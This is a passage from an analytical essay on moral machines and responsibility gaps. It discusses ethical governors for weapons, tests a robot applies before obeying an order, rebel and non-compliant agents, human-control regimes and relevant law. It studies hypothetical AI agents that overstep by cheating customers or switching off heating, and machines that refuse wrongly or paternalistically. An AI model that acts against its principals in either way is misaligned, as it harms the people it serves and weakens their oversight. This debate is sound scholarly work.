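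The conclusion follows from the definition, so it gives us no reason to trust any actual machine. If the shop's agent cheats its customers, Hooker can only say that it was not acting autonomously, but the customers have still lost their money. He also writes that an autonomous machine will not reprogram itself to get around its ethics, because that would be unethical, but an engineer would have to demonstrate this. Hooker claims only that autonomous machines are the best kind, not that anyone should try to build them. Another drawback of his view is that it implies an owner may not throw out an obsolete household robot.

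If the duty belongs to the makers, a machine that carries out a harmful order has done nothing wrong, but its makers may have. This makes blame for some harms easier to assign, because a check on harmful orders is a specific precaution, and investigators can ask whether the makers could have included one and chose not to. The remedy can therefore narrow the culpability gap even when a machine carries out a harmful order.

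### From cash machines to moral reasoners

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes machines, including both software and physical robots, by how ethics enters into their behaviour.

| Type | What defines it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical impact agent | Its actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended this | A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time |
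| Implicit ethical agent | Its makers built safety or security into its design | A cash machine that checks the balance before paying out |
| Explicit ethical agent | It can process ethical information about varied situations and resolve conflicts between principles | A possible future robot that distributes aid after a hurricane |
| Full ethical agent | It makes ethical judgements and has consciousness, intentionality and free will | A normal adult human |

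Cash machines have declined orders for decades. They need no representation of honesty to do so, because a programmer set a limit. The shop could similarly use software that blocks the rejection of any claim its records show to be valid. This would stop the manager's order, but the manager might then tell the agent to demand so many documents that customers give up. A programmer who had not thought of this trick could not have blocked it, whereas an explicit ethical agent might recognise it as the same wrong in another form.

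An implicit agent is thus enough to handle harmful orders that somebody foresaw, and the case for explicit agents rests on the unforeseen ones. Moor considers implicit agents too modest a goal and full agents too ambitious, and he advises engineers to work on explicit agents. He does not think these need consciousness. A chess program plays well without it because it receives the right information and processes it properly.

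The best-known rule for refusing orders is Isaac Asimov's fictional Second Law of Robotics, which requires a robot to obey humans unless an order conflicts with the First Law. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, to allow one to come to harm. A workable system needs narrower rules. Moor points out that the First Law, taken literally, might oblige robots to roam the world preventing harm, and that a robot assistant would interfere with its owner's plans because most plans involve some risk.

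### A governor for weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, named after the device that kept James Watt's steam engine within safe limits. The robot's control software proposes an attack, and the governor checks it before the command reaches the weapons.

The software first turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as that it has identified the target or that the target is close to a hospital. The governor compares these statements with a list of prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of the mission. One prohibition forbids attacking any identified target near a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the robot holds its fire. Even if none applies, it may attack only when the rules of the mission require it to. Finally, the governor searches for the weapon and firing position that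 would do the least damage to the surroundings, and cancels the attack if every option would do too much damage relative to the target's military importance. When the governor blocks an attack, it notifies the operator and identifies the rule.

Under the procedure, the robot does not fire at enemies who have surrendered or are wounded, but calls friendly forces to take them prisoner. A working governor would therefore have stopped the aircraft in Sparrow's story if its sensors had recognised the surrender. Arkin's team openly assumed that machines would eventually be able to tell targets apart in the confusion of battle, and it built the prototype in a simulator. The design shows that engineers can write a prohibition in a form that a machine can apply, but it does not show that a machine would apply it to the right people in a real war.

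Later parts of the design deal with mistakes and disagreements. According to Formosa and Ryan, a component called the ethical adaptor can tighten the constraints in response to results but cannot loosen them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, add a responsibility advisor and discuss what follows if an operator overrides the system.

The governor checks the robot's next action rather than the order that led to it, so it could catch a harm that nobody requested. Nobody ordered the repair agent to turn off a tenant's heating in January, so checking its orders would have found nothing wrong. A governor that checked its actions might have prevented the burst pipes.

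### Five tests for an order

The roboticists Briggs and Scheutz took the other approach and designed tests that a robot applies to an order before accepting it. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, summarise the five tests, which the shop's agent could apply to the order to reject every claim over £50:

1. Knowledge: does the agent know how to do this? It does, since rejecting claims is part of its work.
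2. Capacity: is it able to do it? The deploying company has given it access to the refund system, so it is.
3. Priority and timing: can it do it right now? It has no more urgent task.
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do this for the person who is asking? The manager is its operator, so on the face of it the answer is yes. If a customer had asked it to reject somebody else's claim, the order would fail here.
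5. Permissibility: would doing it violate any principle? It would cheat people of money the shop owes them, so the agent refuses.

Because the agent applies the tests in sequence, it can tell the manager why it has declined. If it stops at the second test, it reports that it lacks access, which the manager may then grant, but if it stops at the fifth, it has to name the principle the order would violate.

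The manager's original order, to cut the cost of refunds, would have passed all five tests. The order itself was fine, but the agent chose to carry it out by rejecting valid claims. Tests on orders therefore need to be combined with something like Arkin's check on actions, especially for agents that receive broad goals and choose the steps themselves.

Other researchers study "rebel agents", Coman and Muñoz-Avila's term for agents that may refuse a goal or plan because it conflicts with their own motivation. "Motivation" here means the program's goals and does not imply that the machine feels anything. Coman and Aha divide rebellion into four stages. In the shop, the agent would first register a change in its situation, such as an order unlike the ones before it. It would then weigh the factors for and against rebelling, announce its refusal, and observe how the manager reacted.

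Slavkovik and colleagues prefer the term "non-compliance" because a machine can have good reasons to decline a command that have nothing to do with its own motivation. In one of their examples, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to go when the pedestrian light is green, but the dog stays put because a driver is running the red light. In another, a robot taxi declines to make an illegal U-turn on an empty street. A cleaning robot may also leave a spill for reasons of efficiency rather than morality, because another robot is due to clean that floor.

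They remark that a machine that does not comply is easy to build, since it need only ignore its user. To refuse responsibly, a machine must give reasons that the user can dispute, and people must be able to override at least some of its refusals. It must also be selective about which commands it examines, because examining every one would make it slow. A simple design refuses whatever is on a fixed list. A more flexible one runs a full check only when something triggers it, such as a low battery or a request that raises a moral concern. A third design checks a random sample of commands and learns from the results which ones to examine more closely.

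### Refusals that machines learn

Formosa and Ryan use Wallach and Allen's distinction between top-down and bottom-up ways to give a machine moral standards. Programmers write the standards as rules in a top-down design, while in a bottom-up design the machine generalises from many examples, as a neural network does. Wallach and Allen thought a mixture of the two was the most promising.

The Andersons collect cases in which ethicists agree about the right action and describe each one by the duties involved, such as preventing harm or respecting a patient's choices. A learning program then extracts a principle that fits the cases, and the machine applies it to new ones. In their reply to critics, they explain that people can read the principle and look up the cases behind each clause. One of their systems is meant to judge when to respect a patient's refusal to take medicine. The Andersons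 would not let a machine act autonomously where ethicists disagree about how it should act.

Language models learn to refuse in another way. A developer writes down how the model should behave, including what it should decline to do, as in Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. During training, people or other models judge which of several replies best fits these standards, and the training makes such replies more likely. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's weights, like everything else it has learned, so the model does not look up a rule when it receives a request.

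Anyone can compare a published standard with what the model does and ask the developer to explain any difference, which helps to make the developer answerable. But the standard does not show how the model reached a particular decision. An engineer can find the line in Arkin's governor that blocked an attack, whereas a language model's stated reason for refusing is also output and may not describe what caused the refusal.

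Such models are also hard to place in Moor's scheme. Czyszczoń (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, classes most current AI systems as implicit agents because their makers hard-coded the safety limits. This reasoning fits a content filter with a list of banned words better than a language model, whose refusals nobody coded one by one. Formosa and Ryan suggest that a network trained on ethical examples could count as an explicit agent if it adjusts its behaviour to new situations. The Andersons would object that an explicit agent should be able to state the principle it acted on.

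A model trained to refuse harmful orders is still a learning machine. Its developers cannot list every order it will decline, just as the makers of the robot dog could not list every way it might learn to walk. Learned refusals can cover tricks that no programmer thought of, but some of the remaining errors will also be unforeseen. The remedy may make harms rarer without removing the kind of unpredictability that led Matthias to describe a responsibility gap.

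### Whether machines need morality at all

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined the reasons researchers had given for building moral machines and found none adequate. They called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and challenged the field to offer better reasons.

They first distinguish being in a morally serious situation from having a moral role in it. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls and warns the operator when a caller's breathing and speech suggest a heart attack. Lives depend on these calls, but the operator makes the decisions. Likewise, nobody expects a therapy dog in a care home to reason about ethics. The philosopher Fabio Fossa, one of Poulsen's co-authors on the reply, answers that Corti is not autonomous because it only supports a person who does the job. Software that ran the whole emergency line would somehow have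 to handle whatever moral judgement the operators now exercise. The shop's agent is like that software, since no employee reviews each claim.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also argue that people who want to prevent harm should make machines safe, not moral. Lift doors have sensors and lawn mowers have guards, and neither needs to reason about right and wrong. Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of case: when a machine would allow harm by doing nothing, when it must choose between the safety of different people, and when safety conflicts with another value. Fossa gives an example of the last kind. A patient who is very weak but of sound mind decides to stop eating and let herself die. A robot that keeps feeding her without hurting her is safe, but it arguably wrongs her.

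Part of this dispute is about words. A rule that stops an agent from rejecting valid claims could be called a safety feature or a moral one, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins would have no reason to oppose it if it were called a safety feature. The real disagreement is about situations that no rule covers. For these, the critics recommend restricting where a machine may operate. AlphaGo's designers could not predict its next move, but this troubled no one because it could only play Go. Robbins later proposed special zones for driverless cars, without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that people outside the zones would be left with human drivers, who are more dangerous, and that a car could still break down inside a zone or an animal could get in.

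The critics' strongest examples are about machines refusing orders. A woman who has had a few drinks tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and will not start. An elderly man asks his robot for a fourth glass of wine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone can say in general what a good machine would do, and they worry that such a machine would restrict people's freedom.

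The replies differ widely. Formosa and Ryan say an ordinary car lock cannot take account of the woman's danger, whereas a moral machine could at least try. Adam Poulsen would never put moral reasoning into such a lock, because it might face a choice where both options do harm. In the wine case, the Andersons would have the robot follow any instructions from the man's doctor, which might mean calling the doctor instead of bringing the glass. The philosopher Erica Neely says the answer depends on what the robot is for. Someone who accepts a care robot to look after his health has agreed to some interference, but a robot that merely extends its owner's reach should fetch the wine. Neely also thinks preventing misuse is a poor reason for building moral machines, since people can misuse almost anything.

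This disagreement among defenders about a glass of wine supports the critics' claim that the right answer is often unclear. It is a good reason for machines to refuse only orders that are clearly wrong and to let people take their own risks. It does not count against refusing orders to cheat customers or bomb prisoners, because there is no comparable doubt that those are wrong.

Some supporters go further and claim that machines would reason better about morality than humans, because they would be impartial and never tired. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that consistency is useful only if the machine is consistently right, which presupposes moral truths that people can know. They add that people who leave moral decisions to machines may lose the skill of making them. Formosa and Ryan reply that a machine can improve on a human without access to any final moral truth. For example, a driver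 with a split second to react acts on instinct, while a self-driving car might have time to consider who is at risk. Formosa and Ryan take the loss of skill more seriously, and see it as a reason to be careful about how many decisions people hand over.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist who builds experimental ethical robots, is sceptical about using them in the real world. He and Dieter Vanderelst showed that changing less than one line of code could turn an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one. The robot's rules occupied only a few lines, so anyone who altered them controlled all its moral behaviour. A machine that can tell which actions would harm people already has much of what an attacker needs to make it choose those actions.

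In the 2019 reply, Winfield nevertheless called the proposed moratorium premature, because explicit ethical agents existed only as laboratory prototypes and nobody had started to develop them commercially. Language models that decline requests and give moral reasons for doing so have since gone on general sale without a prior moratorium.

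## The second remedy: limiting autonomy so that people stay responsible

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, who called for that moratorium, would rather restrict where a machine may operate than give it moral standards. Other writers reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They argue that a machine cannot be responsible because it cannot answer for what it does, so if it decides something by itself, there may be nobody to answer for the decision. But people choose which machines to build and what to let them do, so they can and should keep a responsible person in place.

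In the shop where the manager wants to cut refunds, the AI agent might be allowed to recommend rejecting a claim, but an employee would have to sign the rejection. A customer who lost money could then question that employee, and blame them if they had signed without reading.

### Why machines cannot answer for themselves

Erskine (2024), writing about international relations in *AI and the future of IR*, argues that a machine would have to understand moral requirements, reflect on its reasons for acting and act on the result before anyone could reasonably give it duties or blame it. She does not think this takes consciousness or emotions. She counts most states and many other organisations as moral agents because they have procedures for gathering information, making decisions, reviewing what they did and changing their own rules.

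On this account, machines lack "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise, for their own reasons, the code that guides them. The Phalanx gun has only reactive autonomy, because it pursues aims that people gave it. A learning lift also lacks reflexive autonomy, because it cannot consider whether short waits are worth pursuing. AI agents are harder to classify. Some can rewrite their own instructions and state a reason for doing so, but, as with refusals, the stated reason may not be the cause. Erskine takes no position on whether machines could ever have reflexive autonomy.

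She concludes that today's machines are tools of the people and states that use them. This does not yet solve Matthias's problem, because a machine that cannot be held responsible for a harm may still have been outside anyone's control, as the child soldiers are in Sparrow's comparison.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argues that people are entirely responsible for their robots because they own them and determine their goals, whether by programming them or by choosing how they learn. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, not people whom others own. She holds that, as with any other tool, the operator is at fault for damage, or the manufacturer if the robot was badly made. She compares blaming a robot to blaming a few bad privates for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison run by American forces in Iraq, when the chain of command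 had created the conditions they worked in.

Matthias would answer that this is the old rule about candles, which he thought no longer held for learning machines. Bryson is right that no robot would exist without deliberate human decisions. But like Himmelreich's argument about the commander, this makes owners and makers answerable without showing that they are culpable.

Bryson's best example is about answerability. A train fails to make its scheduled stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning. A member of staff could have apologised and found taxis for passengers with flights to catch. The ticket machine may work in several languages, but it can't do either of these things. She complains that automation lowers the service a company is responsible for, from what a person could reasonably do to what a machine can do.

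Engineers might one day try to build a machine that could take responsibility. Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, objects that people would own whatever they manufactured, and since nobody should own a "moral subject", nobody should manufacture one. This argument may not rule out every responsible machine. Erskine points out that an organisation can have duties even though nobody owes it moral concern for its own sake, and she expects the same of any machine that qualified as a moral agent. Owning such a machine would not wrong it. But Bryson's worry about Abu Ghraib would still apply, because the people in command could use the machine as a scapegoat.

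The philosopher Deborah Johnson (2014) argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* that a responsibility gap would require two separate decisions. People would have to accept machines that nobody can understand or control, and also accept that nobody answers for what those machines do. The first decision does not commit them to the second. She thinks Matthias and Sparrow write as if each technical advance led inevitably to the next, whereas funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what engineers build. She also worries that talk of a coming gap could make people comfortable with it.

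Johnson uses "responsibility" mainly to mean accountability to a client or the public, who can ask questions and impose consequences. A society can decide who is accountable, but that decision can't make a careful engineer deserve blame, as Kiener argued against the blank check. People could therefore hold someone accountable even for a machine that nobody can control. But someone can be fairly blamed when things go wrong only if the machine stays within someone's control, which is the best reason for limiting its autonomy.

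### Obedient tools and tools with limits

A strong version of this remedy holds that machines are tools, so they should never judge their users' orders. The shop's agent would follow an order to reject every claim over £50, and the manager would be as clearly to blame as if she had written the rejections herself. The advantages are that responsibility for the order stays with one person and that no car lock or care robot overrules an adult about a drink. But the customers still lose their money, and blame does not deter a manager who expects never to be caught.

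A weaker version allows a machine to have fixed limits that people chose, as when a cash machine will not pay out more than the balance. Bryson's chapter supports this version despite its title, since she wants people to operate machines correctly "within the limits we set for them". She would even let a robot report someone who mistreats it and avoid that person until its owner knows, unless the owner is the abuser. Such a robot makes no moral judgement, because its builder decided in advance what it should do.

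The weaker version has much in common with the first remedy, and Arkin's governor for armed robots is largely a list of fixed limits. The two remedies differ on orders whose harm nobody foresaw. When the manager tells the agent to demand so many documents that customers give up, supporters of moral sensitivity want the agent to recognise the trick and refuse. Supporters of fixed limits want it to obey or refer the order to another person, and would hold the manager responsible. The refusals that language models learn in training fall under the first remedy.

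### Four kinds of limit

The strictest limit is not to deploy the machine at all, which Sparrow recommends for weapons that choose their own targets. This prevents all the harm the machine would do, but it also gives up all the benefits.

People can also require **a person to approve each action**, as NASA's engineers did when they checked the rover's route before sending it. Someone who sees the action and can reject it has the control, and often the knowledge, that blame requires. But approval is slow, and a person who approves hundreds of actions a day may stop checking them.

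Under **supervision with the power to stop**, the machine acts by itself while a person watches. This is faster, but it works only for harms that develop slowly enough for someone to notice. When the repair agent turned off a tenant's heating in January, the pipes did not burst at once, so a supervisor could have turned the heating back on if the company had one on duty that weekend.

With **bounded tasks**, people decide beforehand what the machine may do, then let it work unsupervised. The Phalanx, with its kill box, is one example. The shop could let its agent pay claims but not reject them, so that its mistakes would cost the shop money but no customer would be cheated. Whoever sets the boundary is responsible for where it lies, though they may know nothing about the machine's individual actions within it.

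These limits can be combined, and how much they leave to the machine varies a good deal. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by how much control people give up. The table applies these levels to the shop.

| Level | What the model decides | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarises a claim for an employee |
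| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | Sends a claim to the quick queue or the careful one |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function | Picks the payment tool and enters the amount |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, in what order, and when to stop | Looks up the order, writes to the customer and settles the claim |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own fraud detector and runs it on every claim |

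Mitchell and her colleagues reviewed product descriptions and research on agents, and compared the benefits and risks for fourteen values, such as accuracy and privacy. They conclude that as people hand over more control, risks to safety, privacy and security grow, though agents may also become more helpful and efficient. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause breaches that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and her colleagues therefore oppose building fully autonomous agents but accept less autonomous ones.

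Their argument is about risk more than responsibility, and they support it with a nuclear false alarm. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and it took people comparing different warning systems to discover the error. The case shows the value of human approval before an irreversible action, though a single case cannot show how often human checks succeed.

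Mitchell and colleagues also draw their line in a doubtful place. An agent that writes code inside a sealed test environment can do less damage than a simpler one with access to a bank account, which they note the agent could empty. Agents that write and run programs have since become everyday tools for software engineers. Elsewhere they define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, they object to missing limits rather than to code, which is much more convincing.

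### Meaningful human control

A person can be nearby without controlling anything important. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed the idea into a theory, based on Fischer and Ravizza's work on responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply this theory to responsibility gaps.

Engineers often say that a person controls a machine if the machine's behaviour depends reliably on what the person does. The theory instead sets two conditions for the whole system of machines, people and organisations:

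- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** for each relevant action of the system, at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can and cannot do. That person also recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

A self-driving car in a dedicated lane, with signs it can read and few surprises, can satisfy the tracking condition even if nobody supervises it. To satisfy the tracing condition as well, the company running it might employ a safety manager who knows when the sensors become unreliable and is authorized and willing to close the lane.

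The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg fails both conditions. Its sensing system did not work properly, so the car did not respond to the most relevant fact, that someone was in its way. Tracing fails when no single person has all the necessary capacities. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe how managers and designers may have the technical capacity to avoid accidents but lack the motivation, while drivers have the motivation but lack the skills. They suggest that too little attention had gone into training such drivers. The legal process nevertheless placed the blame on the safety driver, because the car would have obeyed her if she had intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would also assign some blame to Uber, which chose to test unfinished features on public roads, and to the Arizona authorities, who allowed it in order to attract technology companies. A system can therefore fail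 these conditions and still leave people to blame, even when, as here, nobody was in a good position to prevent the death.

These definitions depend on which reasons count as "relevant". In one sense the car responded very well to Uber's reasons, which were to test quickly. To say that it failed, one has to judge that a pedestrian's safety matters more, and the theory cannot supply that judgement by itself. Only the tracing condition requires a person. The tracking condition is neutral between the two remedies, since either people or a morally sensitive machine could make the system respond to the right reasons.

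Neither condition requires a person to control the machine directly. Khomkhunsorn, who relies on the tracing condition, argues that partial or indirect control is enough for a person to be blamed, and adds that there is little justification for building systems that people cannot control at all.

### Why responsibility has to be divided

Tracing requires at least one responsible person for each action, but not the same person every time. Braham and van Hees (2018) proved in *Voids or Fragmentation* that a simpler arrangement, in which the same people always answer for everything about an outcome, is impossible unless one person has all the power.

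In this model, someone is responsible for a feature of an outcome if they can act as a responsible agent, their action helped cause that feature, and they had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. A "void" is a feature of the outcome that nobody is responsible for. Responsibility is "fragmented" if different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. According to the theorem, any procedure that can never produce a void or fragmentation has a dictator, someone who can bring about any possible outcome whatever the others do.

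One of their examples has three players and three options, and it translates easily to an AI agent. Suppose the developer, the deploying company and the operator each choose whether the agent should run unrestricted, run with restrictions or stay off. They choose separately, and the most cautious choice takes effect, so the agent runs unrestricted only if all three choose that. Each party expects the other two to choose "unrestricted".

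If the developer, the company and the operator all let the agent run without restrictions, and it harms someone, they are all responsible for the same things, because each could have restricted the agent or kept it off. There is then no responsibility void and no fragmentation. If the operator instead keeps the agent off, and people who depended on it suffer, the operator is responsible for every feature of that outcome. The developer and the company are responsible only for the agent's not running with restrictions, which each of them could have expected to bring about by choosing differently. Responsibility is then fragmented, as the theorem implies for a procedure without a dictator. This procedure has no dictator because no party can make the agent run, although any of them can keep it off.

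Braham and van Hees do not recommend dictators, because they think concentrating so much power is dangerous, and impossible where many people decide separately. They consider voids worse than fragmentation, because a void would let culpable managers escape responsibility after a disaster such as the gas leak at Bhopal in India. They therefore accept fragmentation and the quarrels about shares of blame that come with it. Their theorem shows that some combination of choices will cause trouble, but not how often this will happen, and it leaves out the responsibility of groups. It is still a reason against any plan to make an agent's operator solely responsible for everything the agent does, because no operator has enough power over a model that somebody else trained.

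Other definitions of responsibility give more hopeful results. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) count a person as responsible for a bad outcome only if that person had a way to prevent it whatever the others did. They look for procedures that always leave exactly one person responsible. In one example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a man and a woman in the same colour. If they choose costumes separately, none of them can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses last and knows what the two men have chosen, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. An employee who sees an agent's complete plan before approving it is in Ann's position.

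But deciding in a fixed order does not always help. In many American states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both decline and the prisoner turns out to be innocent, neither could have prevented the execution alone, whichever decided first. The same would be true of an AI agent that the company and the operator could shut down only together, so each should be able to stop it alone.

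Someone may also be responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a conference paper that goes unreviewed because the chair never assigned it to a reviewer. The chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible. The paper proves that if a fixed number of people each decide once, in a known order, somebody is always responsible at some level, either for the outcome or for a gap in responsibility. A company that releases an agent without giving anyone the job of stopping it is in the chair's position.

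### Whether society can do without such machines

Matthias's premise that people will keep using learning machines is also an objection to limiting them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the result as a dilemma in which society gives up either human responsibility or the machines. If those were the only options, limiting autonomy would mean losing much of the machines' usefulness.

Most of Matthias's own examples show that there are other options. People could limit waits for the lift to ten minutes, set a speed limit for the robot dog, or approve routes on Mars in advance, since a delay there rarely matters. The machine would still do most of what people wanted from it, and a person would decide how badly it may go wrong.

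The cancer program is a harder case. In places without a pathologist, nobody could approve its results, and withdrawing it would leave some cancers undetected. The designers could still limit it to recommending further tests, never treatment. That would spare patients the worst consequences of a false alarm, but not the distress, and it would not help patients whose cancer the program missed. Matthias's objection has some force here, because a strict limit leads to deaths when a machine does work that no available person can do or check. People may then reasonably prefer a machine for which somebody is answerable, even though nobody may turn out to be culpable.

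### Whether competition removes the human

Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid his trilemma in the short to medium term. When asked, the manager of a large US Army robotics programme quickly assured him that a human would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow expects such assurances to fail for three reasons. Faster missiles and sensors leave less time to respond, and air combat may soon leave too little for a human. The radio link between the weapon and its operator is a weak point that an enemy can jam or attack first. Once one country has weapons that work without approval, weapons that need it will lose, so every other country has a strong incentive to follow.

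Johnson could reply that governments would still be choosing to remove the human. They would, but each might do so reluctantly because it expected the others to do the same. Limits that one country adopts alone are therefore fragile.

The argument from speed applies less widely than Sparrow suggests. It counts against having people approve each action and, to a lesser extent, against having them supervise the weapon, but not against limiting the weapon to a bounded task. The Phalanx acts faster than any sailor could, yet people still decide in which area it may fire. A boundary stored in the weapon itself also still works when communications are jammed. Such boundaries work well for a gun that shoots at incoming missiles, but less well for a weapon that must tell soldiers from civilians in a town, because a boundary around the town does not determine whom the weapon may attack.

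Sparrow raises another difficulty that remains even if a human always makes the final decision. Computers in modern fighter aircraft interpret radar data and show the pilot icons marked as friend or foe. A pilot who fires at a wrongly marked aircraft has approved the attack, but based on information they had no time to check. Whether people in such positions have enough control to deserve blame depends on how well they can supervise machines in practice.

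Competition affects shops as well as armies. A shop that pays someone to read every rejected claim has higher costs than a rival whose agent works alone. Commercial pressure is easier to deal with than military pressure, because a government can impose the same requirement on every company in its market.

### What the rules require

The European Union has done this for some uses of AI. Article 14 of its AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar control. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also generally forbids acting on a match until two competent people have each confirmed it.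 Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, which is close to the tracing condition.

These duties are not yet in force. They were to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for such uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, and the Act does not apply to military systems.

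US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human to approve each attack, but a weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, where Sparrow's argument from speed is strongest. The directive thus relies more on limiting the weapon's task than on human approval of each attack. It is an internal policy, and the department can waive it when it has an urgent military need.

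Neither set of rules binds rival states, though Sparrow's argument about competition would require that. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The checks may matter most, because a government that keeps people in control of its machines needs to know whether its rivals do the same.

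## Who answers when a machine judges its orders

Rules on human control aim to keep a person responsible for what each machine does. A machine that can refuse orders complicates this, because the outcome depends on whether the machine obeys as well as on the order. If it makes the wrong choice, the person who gave the order can blame the machine's decision, an excuse that was not available with an obedient tool. Moral sensitivity in machines may therefore prevent some harms but still leave a responsibility gap for the harms it fails to prevent.

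### One crate, four outcomes

Suppose a warehouse robot has a rated load of 200 kilograms. A supervisor orders it to carry a 240-kilogram crate of oxygen equipment, which a hospital needs, across a floor where a packer is working. Four things could happen:

1. The robot complies, drops the crate and breaks the packer's leg.
2. It refuses, and rightly, because it would have dropped the crate.
3. It refuses wrongly. It could have made this one trip safely, and the delay harms a patient.
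4. It refuses, the supervisor overrides the refusal, and the crate falls on the packer.

The table compares a robot that judges its orders with one that has only a fixed load limit set by the employer. It excludes special insurance for workplace injuries.

| Outcome | Kind of robot | Culpable | Answerable | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, packer hurt | Judges orders | The supervisor, if she should have known the weight; the developer, if it tested the robot's judgement badly; perhaps nobody | Supervisor and developer | Employer, if the supervisor was careless; developer, if the robot was defective |
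| Complies, packer hurt | Fixed limit | The supervisor, on the same condition; whoever set the limit too high | Supervisor and whoever set the limit | Employer, if either was careless |
| Refuses rightly | Either | Nobody for any harm, though the order may have been reckless | Supervisor, for the order | Nobody |
| Refuses wrongly, patient harmed | Judges orders | The developer, if careless; perhaps nobody | Developer, and the employer that relied on the robot | Uncertain |
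| Refuses wrongly, patient harmed | Fixed limit | The employer, if it should have planned for urgent loads | Employer | Uncertain |
| Supervisor overrides, packer hurt | Either | The supervisor, if the risk was unreasonable | Supervisor, and whoever gave her the power to override | Employer, and the supervisor if she accepted liability |

A robot's rated load is like a bridge's weight limit. A supervisor who orders the robot to lift a crate she knows is too heavy is responsible in the same way as Simpson and Müller's lorry driver, who exceeded the bridge's limit. Expecting the robot to refuse does not excuse her, just as having automatic brakes does not excuse a driver for speeding.

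But suppose the crate has no label, it looks lighter than it is, and the manufacturer has assured her that the robot refuses loads it cannot carry safely. Then she reasonably relied on the robot to judge the weight. If the developer also tested the robot carefully, and it misjudged the crate in a way nobody expected, nobody is culpable, and the responsibility gap now arises when the robot checks the load instead of when it carries it.

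A fixed limit makes it less likely that an injury will be nobody's fault. Engineers can thoroughly test a sensor that stops the motor at 200 kilograms, so when it fails, somebody probably set it wrongly or neglected it. But the sensor won't stop a robot from carrying a light crate with a loose lid over the packer's head, which a robot with better judgement might decline to do. A robot that judges its orders may hurt fewer people, but a larger share of the injuries it does cause will be nobody's fault.

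A wrongful refusal is a harm that a fully obedient tool never causes. Like the designers of Matthias's cancer program, the developer could reply that every check makes some errors and that it chose the less dangerous kind. The patient would also have a weak legal claim, since a robot that refuses to exceed its rated load hardly looks defective. A fixed limit could cause the same delay, but the employer would know about it in advance and could keep a forklift ready.

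Even when a robot is right to refuse an order, someone has to follow up. If the supervisor has given three orders in a week that exceed the weight limit, the employer should find out why, which it can do only if someone reads the robot's records.

### Could the machine itself answer?

Sparrow rules out the simplest option, holding the robot responsible for its own mistake, because he thinks nobody can punish a robot that cannot suffer. He adds that a robot able to suffer would defeat the purpose of sending robots to war, since the army would again be risking the lives of beings that matter morally.

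In The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, the philosopher Zac Cogley rejects both claims. He imagines future military robots that feel no pain but respond to moral criticism. They would have "machine guilt", an internal state that records that an action was wrong and how serious it was, and that changes the robot's later behavior. In his view, we blame wrongdoers to mark their actions as wrong and to ask them to acknowledge this. If a robot can act wrongly, acknowledge it and change, then blaming it serves this purpose, and Cogley concludes that the robot deserves blame.

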